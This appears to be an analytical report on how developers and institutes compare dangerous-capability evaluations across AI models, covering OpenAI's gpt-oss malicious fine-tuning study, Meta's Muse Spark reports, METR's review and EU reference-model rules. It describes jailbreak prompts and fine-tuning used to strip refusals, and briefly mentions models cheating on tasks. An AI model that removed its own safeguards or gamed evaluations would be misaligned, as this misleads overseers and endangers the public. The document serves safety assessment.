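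UK AISI tested the same DeepSeek model and found a 5-month lag on short hacking tasks. On the simulated network, the model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was released. The two institutes' findings are therefore closer than their headline figures, and both put the model further behind than DeepSeek itself did.

They later jointly evaluated another open model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but much worse than the leading American models. Kimi K3 helped with the attacks without objecting, so refusals can't explain why it did worse than the American models.

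A government tester may have its own interest in the result. CAISI presented its first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, as finding "shortcomings and risks", and a large DeepSeek lag would make American developers look better. But a small lag would support the case for stronger defences, so it's hard to say which result the US government would prefer. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

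### When a low score is more convenient

A developer assessing whether its model is dangerous has the opposite incentive from one advertising its model. A low score can keep the model below a capability threshold and allow an earlier release with fewer restrictions. If the developer argues that similar models already exist, it also benefits if those models score high.

OpenAI acted against that incentive with Astra. It tested the model without production safeguards, lifted the time limit on ExploitGym to measure the model's full ability, and concluded that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. It then restricted the advanced cyber features at launch. But high scores on hacking tests also have commercial value, and OpenAI put Astra's 100% on ExploitBench in the opening paragraph of its announcement. The same score can advertise a model and delay its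 release, so a developer doesn't clearly benefit from a low result.

For tests of unsafe behaviour, the two incentives point the same way, because a low rate of bad outcomes helps both sales and release. In OpenAI's test of computer-use safety, Astra caused bad outcomes in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Opus 5. OpenAI gave all the models the same generic scaffold, without the extra protections it normally adds in Codex, but notes that safeguards on Anthropic's servers and the tools for controlling the computer still differed. Working safeguards on those servers would have lowered Claude's rate, which favours Claude. OpenAI also selected the tasks to provoke misbehaviour. If it chose them from failures of its earlier models, it may have trained Astra to avoid those mistakes, which would favour Astra. The overall direction of the bias is therefore unknown.

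METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a tester can handle a bias that would make a model look safer than it is. METR looked for reasons why the model's measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes might be too short. Counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, and increasing the token budget beyond 5 million added only a little. METR then projected a pessimistic time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models six months later. It judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for either of the two dangers it was assessing, which were AI systems greatly speeding up AI research and surviving independently of people.

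That conclusion still depends on OpenAI's unverified assurance about elicitation, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication. If OpenAI withheld a technique that doubles the time horizon, accounting for it would raise the current figure to only about five and a half hours, but it would raise the projection to almost 27 hours, beyond the range that METR had argued was safe.

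## Arguing from a setup that favours one's own model: the gpt-oss case

A developer that wants to show its model is not much more dangerous than those already available can give its own model the better setup. If the model still shows little or no lead, the result is more convincing because the setup favoured it. OpenAI argued this way in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download them, run them and train them further.

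### Marginal and absolute risk

The argument concerns *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what existing models already make possible. *Absolute risk* is the risk a model poses regardless of what else is available. Suppose a test measures how much a model can help with biological weapons on a scale from 0 to 100, and models become dangerous at 60. If the best open model scores 70 and a new one scores 71, the new model poses a high absolute risk but adds almost no marginal risk. If the best open model scores 30 and the new one scores 50, the new model is much more capable but still below the dangerous level.

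OpenAI's safety framework sets capability thresholds, which concern absolute risk. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it.

A developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, give this as the reason OpenAI put more weight on marginal risk than it had for earlier releases. It could equally be a reason to put more weight on absolute risk, because nobody can undo a mistaken release.

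### How OpenAI ran the comparison

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if an attacker trained it further. They used *malicious fine-tuning* (MFT), their name for training one's own model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous domain. The training removed the model's refusals and aimed to make one version better at biology and another better at hacking. OpenAI kept both versions private.

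The assumed attacker has technical skill, good training software, access to specialised data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training software, so their result is probably higher than most real attackers could reach with the same money.

None of the other models got this training. The table shows how OpenAI ran each one in its main biology tests.

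| Model | Type | Biology training for the test | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Open weights | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open weights | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | Open weights | No | No |
| Qwen3 Thinking | Open weights | No | No |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Commercial product | None by OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI o3 | Closed | No | Yes |

Perplexity Deep Research, a research assistant, appears to be DeepSeek R1 with a browser and possibly some extra training. It stood in for what someone could do by giving an open model web access.

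The testers also handled refusals differently across models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they used jailbreak prompts, which trick a model into answering, on DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. For o3, they used a helpful-only version to approximate what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. The exception was the hacking tests, where they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

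### Results in biology and hacking

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. The table gives the position of the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b.

| Test | What it measures | Against the open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | About level with Kimi K2 | 1 point ahead |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 | Behind |
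| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Within noise of all three | Behind |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in laboratory procedures that are not online | Clearly ahead | Behind |

Most of the improvement from malicious fine-tuning in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. The released gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. Browsing matters for the comparison because DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 could not browse in these tests.

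Wallace and colleagues therefore also looked at the released gpt-oss without browsing, which is closer to how they ran the other open models. On most of the tests, at least one of those models matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. In the web edition of the model card, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that on most tests an existing open model comes near the *fine-tuned* gpt-oss without any fine-tuning. If so, gpt-oss gained little from a considerable advantage in setup.

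SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests, covering dangerous pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and tested the models by hand. On this wider set of tasks, gpt-oss generally beat DeepSeek R1 but was less reliable and gave less in-depth answers than o3.

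In cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparison model. On professional-level hacking challenges, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. The original had not refused any of the hacking tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. On five simulated company networks, every model scored 0% unless testers gave it hints.

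OpenAI did not run DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 on the hacking tests, so those tests don't directly measure marginal risk among open models. For hacking, OpenAI argues from absolute risk, since it judged every model it had evaluated to be well below High.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new biological capability but does not significantly advance what open models can do. They say the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes instead that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

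### Why a favourable setup can give an upper bound

Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model. They expect most of the resulting differences to "advantage our model", and infer that a comparison model that still outscores theirs must be more capable.

The reasoning depends on the two models' elicitation gaps, measured here from the best score that the assumed attacker could reach. Call the developer's own model A and the comparator B. Each model's best score is its measured score plus its gap, so

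true lead = measured lead + (A's elicitation gap − B's elicitation gap)

If A's gap is no larger than B's, the bracket is zero or negative, so the measured lead is an upper bound on the true lead. Establishing this bound requires knowing only which gap is larger, not the size of either.

Suppose A scores 62 and B scores 58, so A's measured lead is 4 points. The table shows the true lead for two invented pairs of gaps.

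| A's gap | B's gap | A's best score | B's best score | A's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 64 | 65 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 66 | 59 | 7 |

If A's gap is 2 and B's is 7, B is slightly better, but careful elicitation of A has hidden this. A developer who concludes from A's measured 4-point lead that A adds little danger is right, and A adds even less than the lead suggests. If A's gap is 4 and B's is 1, A has more left to gain than B despite its better setup, so the measured lead understates the danger.

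If A's gap is no larger than B's and B still scores higher, B is truly ahead. For example, if B had scored 65 against A's 62, B's true lead would be at least 3 points. A lead for A is harder to interpret, because it may be real or come entirely from the setup. This ambiguity matters little when OpenAI argues that gpt-oss adds little risk, because that argument only requires the lead to be small. The setup then gives a *conservative comparison*, one whose known bias works against the conclusion drawn from it. It would not be conservative if OpenAI used the results to claim that gpt-oss is the best open model for biology.

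An upper bound is also reassuring only if it is low. On SecureBio's tests, the upper bound on gpt-oss's average lead over DeepSeek R1 is about 3 to 5 points, before allowing for noise. None of these tests measures what a few more points would let a novice do, so we can't tell from them whether that bound is low.

The argument is weakest on TroubleshootingBench. Both the fine-tuned and the original gpt-oss lead the open models there by more than chance can explain, so the bound leaves room for a real advance, and the extra training can't be the whole reason for the lead. Browsing is also an unlikely explanation, because the procedures in this test are not online. This result is the study's best evidence that gpt-oss added something to what open models could do, although every model, including gpt-oss, scored below the 36.4% that OpenAI uses as its expert benchmark there.

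### Whether gpt-oss really had the smaller gap

The bound holds only if gpt-oss ended up closer to its best score than the comparators did to theirs. There is good reason to expect this in biology, because fine-tuning removed gpt-oss's refusals, whereas a jailbreak prompt may fail on some questions or make the answers worse. A later SecureBio evaluation, which used tests of the same names, shows how much refusals can matter. Two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of the tests, but scored higher than the model under assessment on the questions they answered.

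OpenAI's knowledge of its own model also biases the comparison in that model's favour. SecureBio still gets this kind of help from OpenAI. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes taking OpenAI's suggestions for eliciting OpenAI's models while keeping control of the method.

But several things could have left gpt-oss with the larger gap. The most specific is its pre-training data, the text a model first learns from. OpenAI filtered out harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, and roughly halved its use of several other biology collections. An attacker could train the model on such material afterwards. If the makers of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 filtered less, their models may already have that knowledge, and gpt-oss may have more to gain from the added training.

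OpenAI responds by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that it had trained without halving the biology collections. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker may get no quick gains from more biology pre-training. But the comparison concerns the halved collections and does not show what would happen if an attacker put the removed documents back, which Wallace and colleagues list as a possible source of further gains.

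Wallace and colleagues describe the fine-tuning data as fairly small and incomplete. It covered code-breaking puzzles well, for instance, but included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Fine-tuning therefore closed only part of the gap between gpt-oss's measured performance and what it could achieve, although the models it was compared with received no such data at all.

The scaffolds were simple, with little more than a browser or a command line. Earlier work suggests that agents do better when the scaffold tracks progress and hands parts of the task to subagents. A better scaffold would invalidate the bound only if it helped gpt-oss more than the comparators. This is possible, since scaffolds often suit one model better than another.

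Wallace and colleagues tried other ways of raising gpt-oss's scores. In hacking, none added more than 4 points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. In biology, taking the most common answer from many runs did not help on Tacit Knowledge, the only test on which they report trying it. These results suggest that the simplest improvements were exhausted, but they don't rule out a larger gain from an untried scaffold.

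The comparators may also have had little to gain. DeepSeek R1, for example, might already have been near its best on these questions, or might have responded poorly to fine-tuning. Its gap would then be small even if OpenAI had put little effort into improving its score, as in the second row of the invented example. Unequal treatment makes it likely, but not certain, that the comparator has the larger gap.

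Perplexity Deep Research was a partial check on this, because its maker had already connected a model to the web. But it had done so for ordinary customers, not to get the most out of the model in biology. OpenAI also says that the browsing software used for DeepSeek R1 in SecureBio's tests introduced some uncertainty.

Fine-tuning DeepSeek R1 in the same way as gpt-oss would have given much stronger evidence. R1's weights are public, so OpenAI had the access it needed. Fine-tuning even one outside model would have shown how much such a model gains from the same training, though OpenAI reasonably points out that it couldn't fine-tune every comparator. The comparison would also have been closer to the real danger, since an attacker with a seven-figure budget would choose whichever open model becomes most capable after fine-tuning.

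An evaluator who can't run that experiment can give a range for each gap instead. Suppose A's gap is between 0 and 4 points, B's is between 3 and 10, and the measured lead is again 4. The true lead is then between −6 and 5. The upper end is above the measured lead because A's gap could be larger than B's. A developer could publish such a range with its reasons, and readers who think the comparator's gap is smaller could redo the calculation.

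gpt-oss probably had the smaller gap on the biology tests where browsing and refusals matter most. The argument for this is weaker on tests of knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

### Noise and the choice of comparators

The upper bound applies to the scores the models would average over many runs, not to a single noisy measurement. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their confidence intervals are several points wide. If two scores are each uncertain by ±4 points, their difference is uncertain by about ±5.7 points, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The true lead behind a measured lead of 4 points could then be anywhere from about −2 to 10, and a cautious developer should treat 10 as the bound.

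Choosing the strongest comparator on each test also tends to overstate how good that comparator is. If three open models are equally good and chance variation gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average, and the new model's lead will look 1.7 points too small. Unlike most of the setup differences, this weakens the safety argument. OpenAI's statement that some open model scores near gpt-oss on most tests relies on choosing the best comparator in this way, so rerunning the top-scoring model on each test would have been a useful check.

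It's still reasonable to compare with the best open model on each test. An attacker can use one model to plan and another to correct a laboratory procedure, and OpenAI found that no single open model did consistently better than the rest.

Leaving out comparators has the opposite effect, because adding a model can only raise the best existing score or leave it unchanged. SecureBio's tests include neither Kimi K2 nor Qwen3, which came out after it had finished its analysis. With them included, the lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1 might have been smaller. In its own tests, OpenAI found both models competitive with the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss.

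Marginal risk also depends heavily on when a model is released. The same gpt-oss model would have looked like a larger advance before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 appeared. A developer can reduce its model's marginal risk just by waiting for a rival to release something similar.

Equal scores don't necessarily mean equal risk either. Wallace and colleagues mention that models may also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune and in how often they make things up. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If another model with the same score needs several such processors, gpt-oss makes that ability available to more people, which the scores don't measure.

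Most of the tests are harmless substitutes for dangerous work, such as repairing an ordinary laboratory procedure. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* explains that developers rely on such tests because no other kind of evaluation allows easy numerical comparison across companies. An argument about marginal risk depends on that comparison, but two models could score the same on the substitutes and still differ in their ability to do the dangerous work.

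### Why absolute risk needs separate evidence

Even a perfect upper bound on the lead does not measure absolute risk. In the first row of the invented example, A scored 62 and B 58, with best scores of 64 and 65. If the dangerous level is 63, both measured scores are below it, but both models could pass it with better elicitation. A would then be dangerous even though it adds nothing to what an attacker could do with B.

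OpenAI's argument about absolute risk instead compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. gpt-oss does worse in most of OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so gpt-oss should be below High too. The same reasoning about gaps may seem to apply here, because gpt-oss got extra training in biology and hacking and o3 did not.

But o3's gap doesn't help this argument, because OpenAI's judgement that o3 is below High may not hold for an o3 with malicious fine-tuning. Gpt-oss at its best therefore has to be weaker than o3 as OpenAI judged it, not just weaker than o3 at its best. Suppose gpt-oss scores 55, o3 scores 58, and a fine-tuned o3 would reach 68. If gpt-oss could gain 2 more points, it would stay below 58 and the argument would work. If it could gain 5, it would reach 60, and the argument would fail even though 60 is still below 68. Giving one's own model more elicitation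 than the comparator protects a claim about marginal risk, but a claim about absolute risk requires the model's own remaining gap to be small.

In hacking, the remaining gap would have to be quite large to matter. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was only 3 points below o3 on the professional challenges, but OpenAI considered o3 well below High, so overtaking it by a few points would probably not have brought gpt-oss to High. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Wallace and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public source code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

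Biology leaves less room for error. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released a few weeks earlier, as High in that domain, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, according to METR (2025). The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests how well models find and fix errors in laboratory procedures. The conclusion that o3 and gpt-oss are below High therefore depends heavily on that skill. OpenAI added training aimed at this weakness, but gpt-oss still did worse than the experts on ProtocolQA, which is good evidence that its weakness there was not just a lack of elicitation.

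Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases, each adding only a small marginal risk, could gradually reach a High or Critical level. Suppose the dangerous level is 80, the best open model scores 60, and each new release beats the best existing model by 3 points. The seventh release scores 81, but every developer could truthfully say that its own model added only 3 points, because each release became part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues conclude that developers of open models should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

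OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* later applied the study's conclusions to two more open models, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning the gpt-oss models without additional biology or hacking data. This is a sensible use of a worst-case estimate, since an attacker who starts from the original gpt-oss could already do more than this fine-tuning did. The estimate would not cover a later version with new biology training.

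### METR's review

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to review its method for malicious fine-tuning. The reviewers saw an early draft of the study, details of the training data, and results from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had tried the method first, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

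METR made 17 of those recommendations, 6 of them urgent. It published its own account in October 2025, including how many OpenAI had implemented.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR also reports that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 as adopted. Neither organisation explains the difference, but it probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI's model card lists a clarification of these criteria among the changes OpenAI made, whereas METR considers the request only partly addressed and doesn't count it.

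The changes OpenAI made mostly affect gpt-oss's own gap. OpenAI added training data closer to ProtocolQA, and METR counts all four of its urgent elicitation recommendations as implemented. OpenAI also replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and reran all the models on the new one. It declined another reviewer's suggestion to generate several attempts and keep the best in every evaluation, because it expected little further gain.

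None of METR's six urgent recommendations to OpenAI was to fine-tune a comparator or elicit it better. The review therefore supports the view that gpt-oss was fairly close to its best score, but it adds little evidence about how far DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 were from theirs, which the upper bound also depends on.

METR describes its review as intentionally narrow. OpenAI's guidelines allowed only recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional evaluations, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. Pre-training gpt-oss again on the filtered documents would probably have taken longer. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed, or a company that retrains the model on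 a large scale for legitimate biology and then publishes the result.

The review also took place under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared risk thresholds in the published study and the earlier draft, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

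METR's main remaining concern is the thresholds, because OpenAI has not published clear criteria for when a model counts as High, such as which expert baselines it must exceed. OpenAI told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, likely threats, available safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which means it sets them before seeing the results. It did not tell METR what they are, why it chose them or how it registers them.

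An outsider can therefore partly check OpenAI's claim about marginal risk by running gpt-oss and other open models on the public tests. The claim about absolute risk is much harder to check, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what score would have counted as High. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them fixed across models. Where new tests make that impractical, it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

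## Risk claims and rules that rest on comparison with existing models

Risk reports, company safety frameworks and European rules all use comparisons with existing models to determine what a new model needs before release. Testing the models under unequal setups can therefore change how many safeguards the new model gets, or who is allowed to check it.

### Meta's claim about cyber risk

Meta's Muse Spark is a closed model that people use through the Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) rates the model's cyber risk as moderate and says it "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape". This is a claim about marginal risk. Meta supports it partly by showing that Muse Spark scores lower than existing models, but the scores being compared often come from different setups.

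| Test | Muse Spark | Comparator | Difference in setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 65.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, 93.0% | Anthropic ran Opus on 37 of the 40 challenges |
| CyberGym (finding flaws in real software) | 43.5% | Claude Opus 4.6, 66.6% | Anthropic used its own scaffold |
| CyberGym | 43.5% | Kimi K2.5, 41.3% | Public leaderboard score, possibly from another scaffold |
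| CyScenarioBench (attacks across several computers) | 0% | GPT-5.4, 11.0% | OpenAI used an older version with 11 scenarios instead of 10 |

The concern here is bias that makes Muse Spark look weaker than it is. The missing challenges can't explain its gap with Opus on Cybench. Even if Muse Spark never solved the three that Anthropic left out, its score on the other 37 would be 70.7%, still 22 points below Opus. Meta also let Muse Spark submit up to 100 answers per attempt, and found that allowing only one would have lowered its score by 5.6 points. If Opus had fewer submissions, this difference helped Muse Spark, which strengthens the evidence that it is weaker than Opus on this benchmark.

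On CyberGym, Meta warned that different scaffolds make scores hard to compare, and then measured the effect by running Opus in its own scaffold. Opus scored 72.2%, so the published gap splits into

43.5 − 66.6 = (43.5 − 72.2) + (72.2 − 66.6), or −23.1 = −28.7 + 5.6

With both models in Meta's scaffold, Muse Spark trails Opus by almost 29 points instead of 23. Meta says chance may account for some of Opus's improvement. The rerun is good evidence that Meta's scaffold is not generally poor, but the scaffold might still suit Opus better than Muse Spark.

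In the transcripts, Muse Spark mostly read the source code and guessed at inputs that would crash the program. Opus compiled the program, added debugging output and ran the project's own tool for generating test inputs. An attacker could tell Muse Spark to work as Opus did, so rerunning the test with that instruction would show how much of the gap comes from a poor strategy that better prompting could fix.

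Kimi K2.5 is the more relevant comparison for an attacker who wants a model without safeguards, because its weights are public. Muse Spark leads it by only 2.2 points, and if Kimi gained as much from Meta's scaffold as Opus did, Kimi would lead by 3.4 points. These scores therefore don't show which model is better.

The strongest evidence for the moderate rating comes from Muse Spark's own results, not from a comparison with another model. Irregular used its own scaffold to run Muse Spark 20 times on each of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios, and the model never completed an attack. If the runs were independent, 200 failures put the average success rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Meta repeated the test in its simpler ReAct scaffold and found no significant difference.

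But Muse Spark solved 19 of Irregular's 27 isolated attack tasks. It seems to have many of the separate skills but fail to combine them, which a better scaffold might help with. Meta later assessed a version that coordinates several agents at once. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* says this version may amplify existing capabilities but stays within the same risk thresholds and adds no "qualitatively new risk vectors". However, if a model fails to combine its skills, amplifying them could be enough to make it more dangerous, so the number of attacks it completes is more informative than whether the risks are new in kind.

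### A near tie with an open model

Meta reached a different conclusion about chemical and biological weapons. With the consultancy Faculty, it wrote 44 tasks based on obstacles that would otherwise stop an attacker. An answer counted as at least "possibly enabling" if it earned half the points on a marking scheme written by experts. The table shows how many tasks each model passed by that standard, alongside the results for three open-weight models that Meta does not name.

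| Tasks | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |
| Total | 30 of 44 | 29 of 44 | 12 of 44 | 6 of 33 |

Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk and added safeguards before release, although anyone can download model A, which does about as well. Meta could have argued that Muse Spark adds almost no risk beyond model A, but its threshold is based on absolute risk, specifically whether a release could substantially contribute to one of several threat scenarios. The similar performance is therefore no reason to relax the safeguards, and it suggests that model A may be dangerous too.

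The setup would have given some support to a marginal-risk argument. All four models had the same prompts, the same jailbreak and no tools, but Muse Spark was also a helpful-only version. This probably helped it, so its true lead over model A may be even smaller than measured, as in the gpt-oss argument.

The grading may have had the opposite effect. Meta used model A to grade every answer, including model A's own. If model A scored its own answers too high, the comparison understates what Muse Spark adds. With totals of 30 and 29, even a slight bias could change the order. Because Meta doesn't name model A, outsiders can't repeat the comparison with another grader.

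Meta's handling of refusals also affects the percentages. Models B and C each passed four of the 16 biological tasks, but Meta's summary gives B 25% and C 29% because it left out two tasks that C refused. C's score on all 16 could be between 25% and 38%. In other cases refusals don't affect the ranking. GPT-5.4 refused 11.2% of the questions in a chemistry test and scored 81.0% on the rest. Its score on all the questions would have been between 72% and 83%, which is still below Muse Spark's 85.6%, leaving sampling error aside.

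Meta also compares safeguards, using a setup that probably favours its own product. On BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology requests, Meta AI refused 98.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 95.4% and GPT-5.4 74.7%. Meta tested its finished product with all its protections, but reached the other models through APIs, which leave out any extra protections in their makers' apps. Such app protections could easily account for the 2.6-point lead over Claude. Meta AI refuses most of these requests, but the result doesn't show that it is safer than the Claude app.

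### When the weights become public

Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning on Muse Spark because it assumed users would have no access to the weights. That is reasonable for a closed model, but Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta has since released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and plans an open version of Muse Spark 1.2.

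The April assessment would not be enough for that open release. Its final rating depends on safeguards such as refusals and monitoring, which Meta can't enforce once the weights are public. The right test would compare a fine-tuned Muse Spark 1.2 with fine-tuned versions of the best open models. Meta has committed to publishing further reports if it deploys the model in substantially different contexts, and an open release surely qualifies.

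An attacker can also choose the setup for an open model. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists several compatible scaffolds and adjustable reasoning effort, so testers have to look for the strongest combination of scaffold and effort in a worst-case test. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg says the company's board is adopting a structure for defining AI safety criteria. If those criteria are based on marginal risk, Muse Glimmer will become part of the baseline for Muse Spark 1.2.

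### Company frameworks that refer to competitors

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses twelve companies' frameworks and finds that several measure risk relative to competitors. This could let standards weaken across the industry over time, just as small marginal risks can add up over a series of open releases.

If a framework lets a company drop a safeguard once a rival has released an equally dangerous model without it, the company has to compare both the models' abilities and their safeguards. These comparisons need different setups. The company should remove refusals and elicit each model's best performance when comparing abilities, but test each product as sold, with all its protections, when comparing safeguards. Running a rival's model once through an API may not measure either properly.

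The company would benefit if the rival's model looked capable and poorly protected. To be conservative, it would therefore use a low estimate of that model's ability and a high estimate of its safeguards' strength, and check that the model is already available to the attackers in question.

A framework could also require a pause only if the company is well ahead of its competitors. The measured lead depends heavily on the tests and the setup. For example, UK AISI put a DeepSeek model 5 months behind leading models, while CAISI put the same model 8 months behind. Whether a rule required a pause at a lead of 6 months could therefore depend on which estimate was used, unless the framework specified in advance how to measure the lead.

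Companies can also use competitors' systems to set the threshold itself. Meta says that they inform its internal risk thresholds for ordinary content safety, as opposed to catastrophic risks, but it doesn't publish the numbers. Readers therefore can't tell whether Meta AI met a fixed standard or one that would loosen if competitors did worse.

The alternative is a measurable limit on absolute risk, but current frameworks seldom set one. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The wording can have legal consequences because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. It is unclear, however, what counts as a violation.

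Frameworks also change, so the same rating may mean different things in different years. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* listed Meta's framework as the Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1. Five months later, Meta rated Muse Spark under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Anyone comparing "moderate" ratings from the two frameworks would also have to compare their definitions of the term.

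### The European Union's reference models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a company reduce the checks on a new model by showing that it is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one.

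The existing model is called a safe reference model, and it has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules.
- The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for other models if the company has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
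- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The second condition makes it hard to use a rival's closed model, because a company learns little about the model's design from a score obtained through an API. An open model could qualify if the company also has the other information it needs. The first condition is more lenient, since a model that was already on the market needs no earlier assessment under the Code.

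The new model must also meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, covering both general ability and the specific risk. And there must be no known difference between the models that is likely to increase the risk materially. The Code allows a negligible margin of error in the scores, and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

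The Code doesn't explicitly require the same setup for both models. The benchmarks must follow its general evaluation rules, which call for state-of-the-art elicitation using scaffolding, tools, computing budgets and fine-tuning. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model. This is closer to giving each model its best setup than to giving both the same one. The comparison works well if the company elicits both models fully, but if the company puts less effort into eliciting the new model, that model can pass when it shouldn't.

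Another problem is that an old score may understate the reference model's capability. Suppose a company judged its reference model acceptable when it scored 60. A better scaffold now raises that score to 70, and the new model scores 66 in the same scaffold. The matched comparison shows that the new model is less capable than the reference model. But the company accepted the risks of a model that seemed to score 60, and a model that scores 66 may be too dangerous. The company should reassess the reference model before relying on it. If the model no longer qualifies as a reference, the Code gives the company six months to find another or complete the checks it skipped on the new model.

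The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but doesn't give a number. The SWE-bench Verified reruns by Bjarnason and colleagues suggest a rough size. Their median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. At that level, with one run per model, the new model would have to score about 3.5 points lower than the existing one before the company could be 95% confident that it isn't really better. With ten runs per model, the gap would have to be about 1.1 points. These figures cover only chance variation between runs, so a difference in elicitation would require a wider margin.

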